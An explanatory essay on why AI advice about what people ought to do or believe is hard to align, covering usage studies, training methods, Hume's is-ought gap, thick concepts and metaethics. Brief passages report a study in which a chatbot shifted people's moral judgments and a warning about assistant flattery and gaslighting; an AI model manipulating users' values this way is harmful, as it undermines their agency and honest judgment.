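# Normative Assistance from AI Systems: Why Advice on What to Do or Think Is Hard to Align

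## What normative assistance is

People use AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude to look things up and to produce text or code, and they also ask them for advice. Some want help with a life decision, such as whether to study engineering, as their parents would like, or art, which they prefer. Others want a moral verdict, as when someone in a family dispute over a sister's wedding asks, "Was I wrong to skip work?" Both cases are among the sample requests in the grading rubric of *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations in which people hand their own judgment over to an AI system. People also ask political questions. *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues, 2026) introduces its work on contentious queries with the example "Should we have mandatory national military service?"

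*For Questions of Ought, AI Could Use Some SAGE Advice* (Milli et al., 2026) defines normative assistance as guidance on what people ought to do or think. The word "normative" often has a narrower sense. *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* (2019) ties it to moral demands. In its example, someone who believes that helping people in need is good ought to help a sick stranger in the street. The broader definition better fits the requests people make of AI systems, because someone choosing between art and engineering may want to know what they ought to do even if they face no moral demand.

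Normative assistance includes at least four kinds of guidance. Moral guidance concerns right and wrong, including what people owe one another. People ask for it both before and after they act, and *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) lists questions about how to act in a dilemma separately from questions about whether some behaviour was acceptable. Prudential guidance concerns what is good for the person asking, in matters such as career, money, health or love. Political guidance concerns what a state or another group should do, where the answer binds people who never asked. The fourth kind is advice on what to believe. For example, someone might ask whether two odd text messages are enough to conclude that a friend lied. Whether the friend lied is a question of fact, but an assistant that says whether the messages are enough is recommending a standard for how much evidence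 a person should demand before thinking badly of a friend.

Real requests seldom involve only one kind of normative question. The choice between art and engineering is prudential if it affects only the student's future, but partly moral if the parents are paying or will one day need support. An assistant that replies "do what will make you happiest" has treated the question as prudential, and a user who hasn't considered which kind of question it is may not notice.

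### What falls outside the term

Supplying information is a different service from normative assistance, though the wording of a request does not always show which one the user wants. "How long should I boil an egg?" contains a "should", but the goal is clear, so the question is factual. "Should I have children?" is not purely factual, because much of what the person is trying to settle is what they want out of life. Legal requests can involve both services. *Legal Guidance in the Wild* (2026) labelled chatbot conversations by what the user was after and found "rights-and-options advice" in 62.5% of them and "information or explanation" in 36.6%, often in the same conversation. A tenant's rights in a given jurisdiction are a matter of fact, but whether to sue the landlord also depends on how much the tenant minds a year of hostility.

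Helping someone carry out a task differs from advising them on whether to do it. One sample request in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* is for a message that politely declines a blind date arranged by the user's elders. The user has already decided to decline, and the assistant supplies the words. Asking whether to decline would have been a request for normative assistance. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) gives a reason to take the difference seriously. Assistance usually serves a task, goal or life plan that the user already has, and an observer can judge the help by how far it advances that aim. When the user's goal is still forming, the observer has no such standard.

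The ethics of an AI system's own actions is a third matter. Whether an assistant should refuse to help someone build a weapon is a question about its conduct, and it arises even if the user doesn't want an opinion. Conduct and advice overlap when an assistant's conduct affects the advice it gives. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) recommends looking for ways to restrict flattery and gaslighting by assistants, because they could pressure users into decisions they would not otherwise have made.

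### How often people ask for it

Published figures that a reader might take for the frequency of normative assistance range from under 1% to 49%, mostly because the researchers counted different things.

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), by a team from OpenAI, Duke and Harvard, is the largest study. It sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. A language model sorted the messages so that no researcher read them, and it put 49% under "Asking". The instructions for that category cover requests for information as well as advice, with examples ranging from what to look for in a health plan to who was president after Lincoln.

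Their topic categories do not isolate normative requests either. "Practical Guidance" made up about 29% of messages, but a message belongs there rather than under "Seeking Information" if the answer has to fit the individual user, whether or not it involves values. Qualifying times for the Boston Marathon count as information, while a training plan adapted to one runner's fitness counts as guidance. Tutoring, which includes questions like "How do black holes work?", makes up 36% of the category, and how-to advice on things like flat tyres and screensavers makes up another 30%. The rest is creative ideas, health, fitness and beauty. In some of those messages, users surely ask what they ought to do, but the figures do not show how many.

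The closest match is "Relationships and Personal Reflection", a category under "Self-Expression" that accounts for 1.9% of messages. One of its examples is a user whose wife is angry and who does not know what to do. Another is a user who is happy about a promotion, so the category also includes messages that ask for nothing. None of the 24 categories is for moral or political questions, so queries about conscription, for example, would be scattered among the others. On a test set of 149 messages, the model's topic labels agreed only moderately well with the most common human label (a kappa of 0.56, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), though the human labellers agreed with one another even less. Compared with them, the model overused Practical Guidance and underused Self-Expression, so the 29% is probably somewhat high and the 1.9% may be low. Even 1.9% is roughly 50 million messages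 a day, since ChatGPT users sent about 2.6 billion a day in June 2025.

OpenAI's newer data keep the same broad categories. *From asking to doing* (2026), which OpenAI published in August, puts the number of users above one billion and still lists practical guidance among the leading uses, with asking the largest category outside work. OpenAI's *Signals individual data*, which runs to September 2026, leaves out business accounts. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a separate study of chat histories that users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan shared for payment, criticizes the company's data because outsiders cannot look inside its categories. Public logs give a partial view. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) reports that Practical Guidance makes up 14.7% of Australian conversations in WildChat, a collection of chats that volunteers agreed to make public, compared with 28.8%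 in OpenAI's global data. About four fifths of those Australian guidance conversations concerned work, which is another reason not to read the label as "advice about life".

Baek, Lee and Shin (2026), in *How You Ask Shapes What You Get*, used a much stricter definition. They counted an opening message only if the user wanted help deciding something about their own situation, and excluded factual and how-to questions with no personal stake. Of 1.77 million English opening messages in public chat logs, 16,447 (0.93%) met this definition. That is likely an undercount. Their first filter discarded about 1.23 million messages, and they reported a miss rate of 0.4% to 1.6% in a sample of the discards. If that is the share of discarded messages that asked for advice, the filter missed between 5,000 and 20,000 of them, and the true figure is between 1.2% and 2%. But their definition also includes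 requests for laptop recommendations, which few would call normative in any interesting sense.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that people asked what they should do in their personal lives in roughly 6% of conversations. Surveys of users give higher numbers because they count people instead of messages. Of 121 participants in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people come to rely on AI advisers, 45% said they asked a chatbot about personal decisions or dilemmas at least a few times a week, and 12% said they never did. Those participants were heavy users and do not represent the public. Still, the survey and the logs are compatible, because someone who sends twenty messages a day and asks for advice three times a week devotes about 2% of their messages to it.

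Personal advice therefore probably makes up a few per cent of conversations. The share of political questions is harder to estimate, since these studies either leave them out or spread them across other categories.

### How developers train an assistant

An AI assistant is built on a large language model. Chatterji and colleagues describe the model as a function that takes a string of words and returns a probability for every word that might come next. Training the model means adjusting the billions of numbers, called weights, that determine these probabilities.

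In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer has the model predict the next word across an enormous body of text and adjusts its weights when it predicts poorly. The resulting model predicts text well but is a poor adviser. Given "Should I leave my job?", it might well continue with a second question, as a post on a web forum would. It has also learned a great deal of human advice and moral argument by this stage, because people write so much of both.

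Post-training turns the predictor into an assistant. Developers often begin by showing the model examples of good answers to imitate. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, the answers are scored by various means, and the developer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

In training on human preferences, people compare two answers to the same message and pick the better one. The developer uses many of these choices to train a second model, called a preference model, to estimate how much people would like an answer. Its score serves as the reward. The method needs people's choices but doesn't need a correct answer, so it works as readily for a poem or advice as for a sum.

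Developers can also write down principles and have a model judge answers by them. Anthropic calls its document a constitution. In one round of training on relationship advice, the company had Claude write two answers to each invented situation, and a separate copy of Claude graded how well each answer followed the constitution. People still decide what counts as good, but they do so when they write the document rather than by judging each answer.

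When a task has a correct answer, a program can score the response without relying on anyone's opinion of it. For example, the program can compare a solution to a mathematics problem with the known result, or run the model's code against a set of tests.

Developers combine these methods in one assistant and usually test it in similar ways. Some tests use questions with known answers, and in others people choose between two replies to the same message.

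### What alignment means for an assistant

Alignment is the effort to make an AI system behave as people want it to, and much of the difficulty is deciding which of their wants should count. A research brief from IEAI (2026), the AI ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich, draws on work by the philosopher Iason Gabriel to list instructions, preferences, interests and values as separate targets. These can differ within a single request. Suppose a user writes at midnight, "Draft my resignation letter, I'm sending it tonight." The instruction is to write the letter. The user would probably prefer to get it without a lecture. It may be in their interest to sleep on it, and their values may include loyalty to a team that their departure would leave short-handed.

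*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) also argues that current training already aims at something other than preferences. Training for helpfulness and harmlessness and training on a constitution both teach a model principles for how to assist people, which is separate from learning what a particular user wants. If that is right, the developer has taken a position on what good advice looks like before any user asks for it.

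An assistant can change what someone thinks is right without making a factual error. If its answer to a would-be art student opens with accurate figures on salaries, unemployment and debt, then adds a true remark about how much the student's parents have sacrificed, the student might enrol in engineering and come to believe that wanting art was selfish. An equally accurate answer that began with what people regret in middle age might have left the student with the opposite conviction. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that a chatbot instructed to shift the moral judgments of 53 people did so. Milli and colleagues argue that the main danger with questions like the student's is a loss of user agency, meaning people's ability to reach a conclusion by their own judgment and for reasons they accept.

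## Factual questions, normative questions and mixtures of the two

The would-be art student could get two accurate answers that supported opposite choices because figures alone cannot settle what to study. A factual question is about how things are, were or will be, while a normative question is about what someone ought to do, think or value. Most requests for advice are mixed, meaning that the answer needs both factual claims and at least one value judgment. A rough test for a normative element is whether the question would still be open if everyone knew and agreed on every relevant fact. "Should I study art?" might still be open in that case, but "How much do illustrators earn?" would not.

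Whether a question is factual or normative doesn't depend on how certain we can be of the answer. How many people sneezed in Paris on 1 March 1802 is a factual question, though nobody will ever find out. The judgment that it is wrong to torture someone for fun is normative, though almost nobody doubts it. The word "ought" doesn't always signal a normative claim either. A chess player in check ought to move the king, block the attack or take the attacking piece, but this "ought" only reports the rules of chess. A claim about what most Australians think people ought to do is also factual. So an assistant that answers "Is it wrong to read my son's messages?" with "Many parents think so" has reported what parents believe without saying whether it is wrong.

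### Hume and the missing premise

The best-known account of why facts leave normative questions open comes from the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume. In Book III, Part I of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, he complains that writers on morality begin with statements about God or human affairs that use "is", then move without notice to statements that use "ought". Hume argues that "ought" expresses a relation the earlier statements did not contain, so the writer must give a reason for introducing it.

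The argument "Your manager claims credit for your work, so you ought to leave" is valid only with an added premise such as "People ought to leave managers who claim credit for their work", which also contains an "ought". An employee who rejects that premise can accept the claim about the manager and still decide to stay.

Charles Pigden, in *Hume on Is and Ought*, stresses that the gap between "is" and "ought" proves little about morality. He traces Hume's argument to a principle that many people accepted at the time, that a valid argument's conclusion contains nothing that isn't already in its premises. By the same principle, no one can reach a conclusion about hedgehogs from premises that never mention them, but this doesn't make facts about hedgehogs a matter of taste. Hume also made a stronger claim, that a person who examined a wilful murder from every side would find motives, passions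 and thoughts, but would not find its vice until they noticed their own disapproval. A reader can reject that claim and still accept the gap, because whether normative questions have true answers is a separate dispute.

Logicians have tried to find counterexamples to the rule. Arthur Prior's best-known one, which *Minding the Is-Ought Gap* repeats, infers from the fact that tea-drinking is common in England that either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be shot. The inference is valid and its conclusion contains an "ought". But on Pigden's analysis, the argument would stay valid if any other phrase of the same type replaced "ought to be shot", so this "ought" guides nobody. Gillian Russell proves a precise version of the rule in *How to Prove Hume's Law*.

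John Searle's objection is more famous and harder to dismiss. In *How to Derive "Ought" from "Is"* (1964), he starts with Jones saying, "I hereby promise to pay you, Smith, five dollars." From this he infers in turn that Jones promised to pay, placed himself under an obligation to pay, is under that obligation, and ought to pay. Searle thinks anyone who understands promising will accept each step, since to promise is to take on an obligation.

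Thomson and Thomson replied that a promise obliges someone only if other things are equal, meaning that no stronger duty overrides it, such as a duty to save a relative from destitution with the same money. The claim that other things are equal is therefore a moral premise. Pigden thinks part of Searle's argument survives this reply, because "if nothing overrides the promise, Jones ought to pay" is still a moral conclusion. He puts more weight on R. M. Hare's reply that Searle has shown only what Jones ought to do according to the rules of promising, much as being in check determines only what a player ought to do according to the rules of chess.

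Hare's reply fits the way people ask for advice. A user who writes "I promised to lend my brother the money, but he's gambling again. Do I have to?" already knows what a promise is and wants to know whether to keep this one.

### Moore's open question

G. E. Moore argued in *Principia Ethica* (1903) that we cannot close the gap between factual and normative claims by defining "good" as, for example, "pleasant". If "good" meant "pleasant", facts about pleasure would already be facts about what is good, and the argument would need no extra premise. But asking whether something pleasant is good would then be the same as asking whether something pleasant is pleasant, and anyone who asked it in earnest would show that they did not understand the word. People do ask in earnest whether pleasant things are good, and others understand them, so "good" does not mean "pleasant". Moore applied the same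 test to a subtler proposal, that the good is whatever we desire to desire, and found that people could still sensibly ask whether it was good to desire to desire something. He thought every other definition of this kind would fail too.

The argument also applied to a definition in Moore's own book, which said that what a person ought to do is whatever will produce the most good. Bertrand Russell pointed out that people can sensibly ask whether they ought to do what produces the most good. Moore soon gave up the definition, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005).

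Since the 1970s, the most influential objection to Moore's argument has been that two words can differ in meaning and still refer to the same thing. Water is H2O, but a person can understand the word "water" without knowing this, and chemists had to discover it by experiment. Goodness might likewise turn out to be pleasure, or some other property that science could study. Moore's defenders answer that "water" refers to whatever explains the behaviour of the stuff in lakes and rivers, which chemistry can identify, but that the meaning of "good" does not leave something for science to identify in this way. Philosophers have not reached a consensus.

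An adviser does not have to resolve this objection first. It concerns what goodness is, and its supporters grant that "good" and "pleasant" are different concepts, so a student who learns that engineering would make them happier can still ask whether they ought to study it. The advice "Do what will make you happiest" assumes that happiness should decide the matter, and the student may not agree.

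### Cases that are hard to sort

Some advice that looks normative is close to factual because the goal is already clear, as in advice on how to boil an egg. "If you want to save money, cook at home" implies that cooking at home costs less than the alternatives. It also assumes that people should take the steps that achieve their goals, which hardly anyone disputes. Hume counted mistakes about how to achieve a goal as mistakes of fact. In his example, a man wrongly believes a distant fruit is delicious and then picks the wrong way of reaching it. Hume thinks the man deserves sympathy rather than blame for both errors.

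Users seldom specify their goals completely. The quickest way for someone to save money might be to stop flying home to see their mother, but they probably don't want to save money that way. "Should I pay off my mortgage early?" becomes a calculation if the user wants as much money as possible at sixty-five. If the user hates being in debt, the answer may be different even at the same interest rates. An assistant that runs the calculation without asking what the user wants has chosen the goal itself, and it presents advice that depends on that goal as if it were unconditional.

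Words such as "cruel" and "toxic" are difficult because they describe and judge at once. In 1985, the philosopher Bernard Williams called such concepts "thick", in contrast with "thin" ones like "good" and "ought". He said that thick concepts are both guided by the world, because the facts determine whether they apply, and action-guiding, because when they apply, someone often has a reason to act. *Williams on Ethics Knowledge and Reflection* gives the example of infidelity. An accusation of infidelity condemns the accused, but the accuser has to withdraw it if the accused broke no relevant agreement.

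Philippa Foot thought that thick words, which both describe and evaluate, could take an argument across Hume's gap from "is" to "ought". If a remark causes offence by indicating a lack of respect, she argued, nobody can consistently deny that it is rude, and to call it rude is to condemn it. Critics reply with examples of thick words whose evaluations they reject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* uses "lewd", since a person can agree that something is an overt sexual display and think no worse of it. Likewise, someone could accept Foot's description of the remark without condemning it. This reply may not be decisive. Foot had noted that a dried plum is still a prune even if someone refuses to use the word, and a remark could be rude in the same way.

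When someone asks how to handle a toxic boss, the word "toxic" both describes the boss and judges them, and an assistant that repeats it endorses that judgment without having heard the boss's side. Records of what people choose leave out this kind of detail. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that preferences fail to capture the thick content of human values. For example, if someone preferred a gentle reply to a harsh one, the choice alone does not show whether they found the harsh one cruel or just too long.

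Questions about what to believe are hard to classify as factual or normative because they are so often about facts. Suppose the two odd text messages make it 70% likely that the friend lied. One person may think that is enough to believe it, while another thinks a friend deserves the benefit of the doubt up to 95%, because a false accusation would do more harm than an undiscovered lie. They agree on the probability but disagree about how high it must be to justify belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists "gullible" as an example of a thick concept, and calling people gullible means saying that they believe things on too little evidence. Often the choice of standard makes no difference. The evidence that the earth is round meets any standard that people seriously propose, so an assistant can treat "Should I believe the earth is round?" as a factual question.

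### Splitting a mixed question: the care home

Suppose a daughter writes, "My father has dementia. Should I move him into a care home?" Several factual questions could change the decision. How likely is he to fall at home with the help he has now, and how likely would he be to fall in the care home? What would the care home charge, and who would pay? How fast will the illness progress, and will he still recognise his own house in a year? She can find the charge on a price list, but a doctor may be able to give only a wide range for how fast the illness will progress. All of these questions are factual, even those that nobody can answer yet.

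His wishes belong only partly on the same list. It is a fact that he said at seventy that he never wanted to leave his house, and it may also be a fact that last week he asked to go home while sitting in his own kitchen. How much a wish from before the illness should count against his comfort now is a question of value. Similarly, facts determine his chance of breaking a hip, but how much freedom he should lose to reduce that risk is a question of value. The daughter can also count the nights of sleep she has lost and the hours she has cut at work. Some families would say that she is entitled to weigh these against her father's wishes, and others would be ashamed to hear her mention them.

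She might accept that his wishes, his safety and her own life all matter and still not know what to do, because they conflict. She then has to decide which to compromise in this case, and by how much. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* warns that some values may be incommensurable, meaning that they can't be measured on a common scale, and that a single utility score neglects this. If so, even a precise estimate of the risk of falling won't settle how many avoided fractures would be worth as much as a year in his own house.

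In this invented case, the daughter has a brother who agrees with her on every fact. Both accept that the move would cut their father's chance of a serious fall over the next year from 30% to 15%, and that the fees would use up the value of the house. They also accept that he will probably stop recognising the house within eighteen months, that he always wanted to die there, and that she will lose her job if he stays. The daughter concludes that he should move, because she believes nobody should have to give up their livelihood for a wish that the person who holds it will soon have forgotten. Her brother concludes that their father should stay for now, because he believes a family should honour a parent's wishes about the end of life for as long as the parent can still take comfort in them, whatever the family has to give up.

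Each sibling's conclusion follows from its premises, and neither has a fact wrong. A better estimate of the risk of falling would not show that either was mistaken. New facts could still change a sibling's mind. If the chance of a serious fall were 80%, the brother might give in, but only because he limits how much danger he would accept to honour a wish, and 30% is below that limit.

Real families seldom agree on so much. They tend to argue about facts and values together without noticing which is which. The brother may be picturing a locked ward when the home on offer has a garden and lets relatives visit at any hour. Separating the factual questions from the value questions would reveal this. The first step is to list the options, including ones the question omits, such as a paid carer at night. The next is to list the facts that would change the answer and why each one matters. The last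 is to ask whether a person could accept all the facts and still reject the conclusion. If so, the conclusion depends on a value premise, which the daughter needs to see because she may not hold it.

### Value judgments in factual wording

"Is this drug safe?" is worded as a factual question, and much of the answer is factual, such as how many people suffer which harms at what dose. But nearly every drug harms some of the people who take it, so "safe" has to mean that the harms are rare or mild enough to accept, given the drug's benefits and the alternatives. A one in ten thousand chance of liver failure might be acceptable in a drug that cures leukaemia but not in one that relieves hay fever. The user may only want to know whether a regulator has approved the drug, which is also a factual matter. But a regulator that approves a drug has judged its risks acceptable for patients in general,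 and a pilot, who has to stay alert at work, may judge the risk of drowsiness differently.

The question "Is my partner manipulative?" leaves even more to judgment. The user might say that her partner goes silent for days after she sees her friends and tells her that nobody else would put up with her. Whether he did these things, how often, and what he intended are factual questions, and an assistant has only her account to go on. "Manipulative" adds a judgment about which ways of influencing a partner are unfair. Sulking, pleading and threatening to leave can all change what a partner does, and couples differ over which of them they will tolerate. No regulator sets a public standard here, as one did for the drug. Because "manipulative" is a thick word, an assistant that replies "Yes, this is manipulative" also gives the user a reason to leave him, even if it offers no advice about the relationship.

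An answer can favour one side without using evaluative words. Suppose an assistant tells the daughter that her father has a 30% chance of a serious fall in the next year, that the care home has staff awake all night, and that carers who go months without proper sleep often become ill. Or suppose it says that the fees would use up the value of the house, that some people with dementia become more confused after a move, and that her father has lived in the house for forty years. Every sentence in both answers could be true, and neither contains an "ought", but most readers would see that the first favours the move and the second favours staying.

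An assistant cannot mention every fact about the case, so it has to choose the ones that bear on the decision. Even a plain list of relevant facts therefore depends on a view of what matters. The risk of falling, for example, is relevant only if his safety matters. The wording of a single fact can also reflect values, since a 30% chance of a serious fall and a 70% chance of avoiding one are the same estimate with a different emphasis.

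Some selections are still better than others, and one way to compare them is by what matters to the user. If the daughter has said the family can easily afford the fees, she loses little when an answer leaves them out. If her father's wishes matter most to her, an answer that omits those wishes could mislead her more than one that gets the fees slightly wrong.

### Putnam's objection

The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that facts and values are entangled, so claims cannot be divided neatly into the two. His main evidence was words like "cruel". A historian who writes that a king was cruel both describes and condemns him, and Putnam denied that anyone could separate the sentence into a neutral description and added disapproval. He also found values within science, because scientists prefer simple, coherent theories, and he considered simplicity and coherence to be values.

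An argument by John McDowell, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts*, supports Putnam on the first point. McDowell thought that an outsider with no grasp of the sexual morality behind the word "chaste" could not predict which new cases insiders would call chaste. If the word were a neutral description with approval attached, the outsider could learn the description and make those predictions. If McDowell was right, insiders use their values to decide where the word applies, and nobody can extract a purely factual part that covers the same cases. In the care-home example, if the brother said, "He would lose his dignity in there", the sentence would then not fit on the list of facts or on the list of values.

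Splitting a question into factual and normative parts does not require the strict distinction that Putnam attacked. The Internet Encyclopedia separates a strong distinction, on which evaluations cannot state facts at all, from a weak one, which marks some terms as evaluative and leaves open whether they also state facts. Thick words are a problem for the strong distinction but not for the weak one, which is all the care-home method needs. Putnam himself accepted that distinguishing ethical judgments from other kinds is useful for some purposes, but he rejected the idea that every claim falls wholly on one side. As the Stanford Encyclopedia notes, it may be vague whether even "honest" is purely descriptive or partly evaluative. Other cases are still clear. For example, the care home's monthly fee is a fact, and it does not settle whether a daughter has a duty to give up her career for her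 father.

When the siblings disagree over a word like "dignity", they can ask each other what they expect to happen in the home, such as who would wash their father and whether he would choose his own clothes. They may find that they had pictured the home differently. If they agree on all of that and still disagree about his dignity, they disagree about values, even if neither can say which part of the word's meaning is description and which is judgment.

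## What it means that there is no ground truth

To mark an assistant's answer to the daughter's question about the care home right or wrong, a developer would need an accepted correct answer to compare it with, which researchers call the ground truth. For a sum, that is the total, but for the care home the developer has only the opposing conclusions of the daughter and her brother.

People often say that normative questions have no ground truth, but this conflates three claims. The metaphysical claim is that there is no fact about whether the father should move. The epistemic claim is that there may be such a fact, but people have no agreed method of finding it. The operational claim is that nobody has an accepted answer to score the assistant against.

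One of these claims can be true when another is false. There is a fact about how many red cars are parked in Lyon right now, and everyone knows how to find out, but nobody has counted them, so there is no accepted answer. A utilitarian, who judges acts by how much happiness they produce, and a Christian who consults scripture have no agreed method for answering moral questions, but both can accept that slavery is wrong. Even someone who thinks there are no moral facts could see that almost everyone condemns slavery and mark an assistant's answer by that standard.

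In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) use "normative ground truth" in the metaphysical sense, to mean reasons that hold regardless of what anyone thinks. They ask who should choose the norms that AI systems follow and distinguish three uncertainties: whether a normative truth exists, whether it is unique, and whether anyone can know it.

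The metaphysical claim concerns both whether a right answer exists and whether there is only one. If what the siblings owe their father depends on the traditions of their culture, there is a fact about what they ought to do, but the right answer might be different for an otherwise identical family elsewhere. The epistemic question is whether anyone can know the right answer. That would require a reliable method for identifying the relevant reasons, measuring their strength and combining them into a verdict. The siblings could identify the same reasons, including their father's wishes and her livelihood, and still have no agreed way to measure one against the other.

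Steingrüber and Baum point out that law and manners, as well as morality, affect what people ought to do. People disagree about whether politeness or a legal duty can ever outweigh a moral reason, so someone who is sure of the moral answer may still be unsure what to do.

People can still choose sensibly under this kind of uncertainty. Steingrüber and Baum discuss one rule for doing so, from the philosophers MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord. A person weights each moral theory by how plausible it is, scores every option under each theory, and picks the option with the highest weighted total. The daughter could follow this rule if she accepted it and had weights in mind. But a developer who used it to write an answer key would not produce an accepted answer, because people dispute both the weights and the rule.

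### What the metaethical theories imply

Theories about the nature of morality belong to a branch of philosophy called metaethics. Their supporters disagree mainly about the metaphysical claim.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005), moral realists agree that moral claims report facts and that at least some of these claims are true. Many realists add that the facts do not depend on what anyone thinks. Dancy says in *Moral realism* (2011) that people cannot make an action right by agreeing that it is, any more than they can make a bomb safe that way. Realists therefore reject the metaphysical claim for at least some questions, but they can still accept the epistemic one. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* points out, facts that do not depend on our minds are the ones we could all be wrong about.

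Relativists hold that a moral claim is true or false only relative to the traditions, convictions or practices of a group. "Polygamy is wrong" might be true relative to one society and false relative to another. Once someone names the group, studying its standards is a way to find out whether the claim is true relative to that group. But a person who asks an assistant about polygamy may not name a group, and may belong to several that disagree. Relativism also doesn't imply that the assistant should go along with whatever the user's society accepts. "We should tolerate other people's standards" is a further moral claim, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004), most philosophers deny that relativism implies it.

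Constructivists hold that moral facts exist but that people in some sense make them, for example through the principles they would agree on if they reasoned together fairly. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates how facts can depend on people with the example of a diamond, which is made of carbon whatever anyone thinks but is worth $1,000 only because people value it. Constructivists think moral facts are more like the diamond's price than its composition. They reject the metaphysical claim, but the epistemic one may still hold. People can usually find out a price, but it may be very hard to find out what they would agree on under conditions that have never existed, and constructivists disagree about which procedure makes moral facts.

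Expressivists hold that moral judgments express attitudes instead of describing facts. A. J. Ayer, an early expressivist, wrote in 1936 that "Stealing money is wrong" does roughly what "Stealing money!!" does in a disapproving tone. If expressivism is right, the metaphysical claim is true, because someone who says that stealing is wrong isn't trying to state a fact. Ayer's view has difficulty explaining how people reason with moral sentences, since someone who says "If it was wrong to lie to her, I should apologise" has not yet disapproved of anything. Many later expressivists let people call moral claims true, but only in the sense that calling "Stealing is wrong" true repeats that stealing is wrong, which gives a tester nothing further to check an answer against.

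Error theorists agree with realists that people who make moral claims are trying to state facts, but they think there are no such facts, so nothing is really wrong or obligatory. Atheists take a similar view of claims about God. Error theorists accept the metaphysical claim for all of morality, though they could still think that some answers about a student's own interests are better than others.

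No theory on this list settles the operational claim, because whether people accept an answer is an empirical question. Even if realists are right that there is a truth about conscription, they can't tell the developer what it is in a way that everyone will accept. An error theorist can still list verdicts that nearly everyone shares. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, about 62% accepted or leaned towards moral realism, so a developer who relied on the metaphysical claim would be siding with a minority in a dispute that nobody has to resolve to train an assistant.

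### The argument from disagreement

The best-known argument for the metaphysical claim begins with how much people disagree about morality. J. L. Mackie, an error theorist, gave the standard modern version in 1977, and Tersman (2021), in *Moral Disagreement*, examines its steps. With the premise it needs added at step 4, the argument runs:

1. Moral codes differ between societies, between periods, and between groups within a society.
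2. One explanation is that moral codes reflect ways of life. In Mackie's example, people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, and not the other way round.
3. This is a better explanation than the idea that people perceive objective values but mostly perceive them badly.
4. If the best explanation of people's moral beliefs makes no use of objective values, nobody has good reason to think such values exist.
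5. So nobody has good reason to think that objective values exist.

Mackie accepted that the first step proves nothing by itself. Scientists also disagree, and nobody concludes from this that there are no scientific facts. But he thought scientists disagree because they are speculating from inadequate evidence, whereas moral disagreement comes from how people live.

Tersman points out that Mackie's explanation is neutral about whether moral facts exist. Even if people approve of monogamy because they practise it, monogamy could still be objectively good or bad. The first three steps therefore show only that differences between moral codes do not support realism, which is unsurprising. The fourth step needs a theory that explains, without mentioning moral facts, why people make moral judgments at all, why they disagree, and why they sometimes come to agree. If someone had such a theory, the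 argument would be serious.

A common reply to Mackie is that many moral disagreements come from disagreements about facts. Two people may disagree about the death penalty because one believes it deters murder and the other does not. Even people who disagree about polygamy might be applying the same basic principles to societies in different conditions. Realists also argue that self-interest gives people a motive to reject any moral view that condemns what they do. Derek Parfit added that philosophers have pursued moral reasoning without religious constraints for only a short time, so it is too early to give up on agreement.

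How widely this reply applies is an empirical question. Philosophers call a disagreement radical if it would persist even in the best achievable conditions for inquiry, with everyone well informed and reasoning well. The siblings' disagreement over their father looks radical, but it is invented, so it cannot show how common such disagreements are. A possible real example comes from the psychologists Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett, who studied why some kinds of violence are more common among white people in the American South than in the North. They attributed the difference to a culture of honour, brought by settlers from herding societies, that permits harsh responses to small insults. A reputation for violent retaliation helped protect herding families, whose cattle were easy to steal.

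John Doris, Alexandra Plakias and Stephen Stich argue that no factual mistake explains this difference, so the difference might persist under ideal conditions. Their conclusion is tentative because Southerners and Northerners might converge if both reflected on whether their views about insults fit their other beliefs, and Cohen and Nisbett's evidence cannot rule that out. Tersman thinks it is too early to estimate confidently how much disagreement is radical, partly because philosophers have not agreed on what counts as a failure of reasoning. For example, they disagree about whether emotion distorts moral judgment or sometimes improves it.

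Realists can also reply that even radical disagreement doesn't show that there is no truth. To conclude this, a critic has to assume that people would agree on moral truths in favourable conditions. Realists could deny that assumption, but most do not want to, because moral facts that nobody could ever discover would be of little use. They tend to claim only that people can know some moral facts in favourable conditions, which is compatible with permanent disagreement about others. Enoch, in *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism*, concludes that some arguments from disagreement clearly fail and that others challenge realism more than they refute it.

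Disagreement gives better support to the epistemic claim. The philosopher Sarah McGrath argues that a belief isn't knowledge if someone denies it and you have no more reason to think they are mistaken than to think you are. On this principle, few people know whether the death penalty is wrong, even if there is a truth about it. But capable philosophers reject the principle, so by its own standard its supporters may not know that it is true. It also applies only where people disagree, so it doesn't challenge beliefs that almost everyone accepts, such as that pain is bad and that parents should look after their children.

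### Slavery and other points of agreement

Almost nobody now defends slavery, so a developer can treat "Slavery is justified" as a wrong answer without knowing which metaethical theory is correct. The operational claim is therefore false in this case.

Some realists think that agreement about slavery also counts against the metaphysical claim. People once argued fiercely over slavery and now mostly agree, perhaps because they discovered the truth, as scientists did about the age of the earth. Tersman warns that a theory based on ways of life might also explain this agreement. If people condemn slavery because they live in economies without it, their agreement isn't evidence that they discovered a truth. Realists also point out that most people believe slavery would still be wrong if everyone approved of it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, part of what is at stake in the debate is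 making sense of the thought that slavery's wrongness is not just a matter of taste or social practice.

An accepted answer can be false. In a society that relied on slavery, an answer key based on majority opinion might have listed slavery as acceptable. Realists can say that the key would have been wrong even then. A relativist who ties moral truth to what a society accepts would have to say that the answer was true relative to that society, and many people consider this a good reason to reject this kind of relativism. A tester who scores against today's accepted answers runs the same risk, since some near-universal verdicts might be mistaken.

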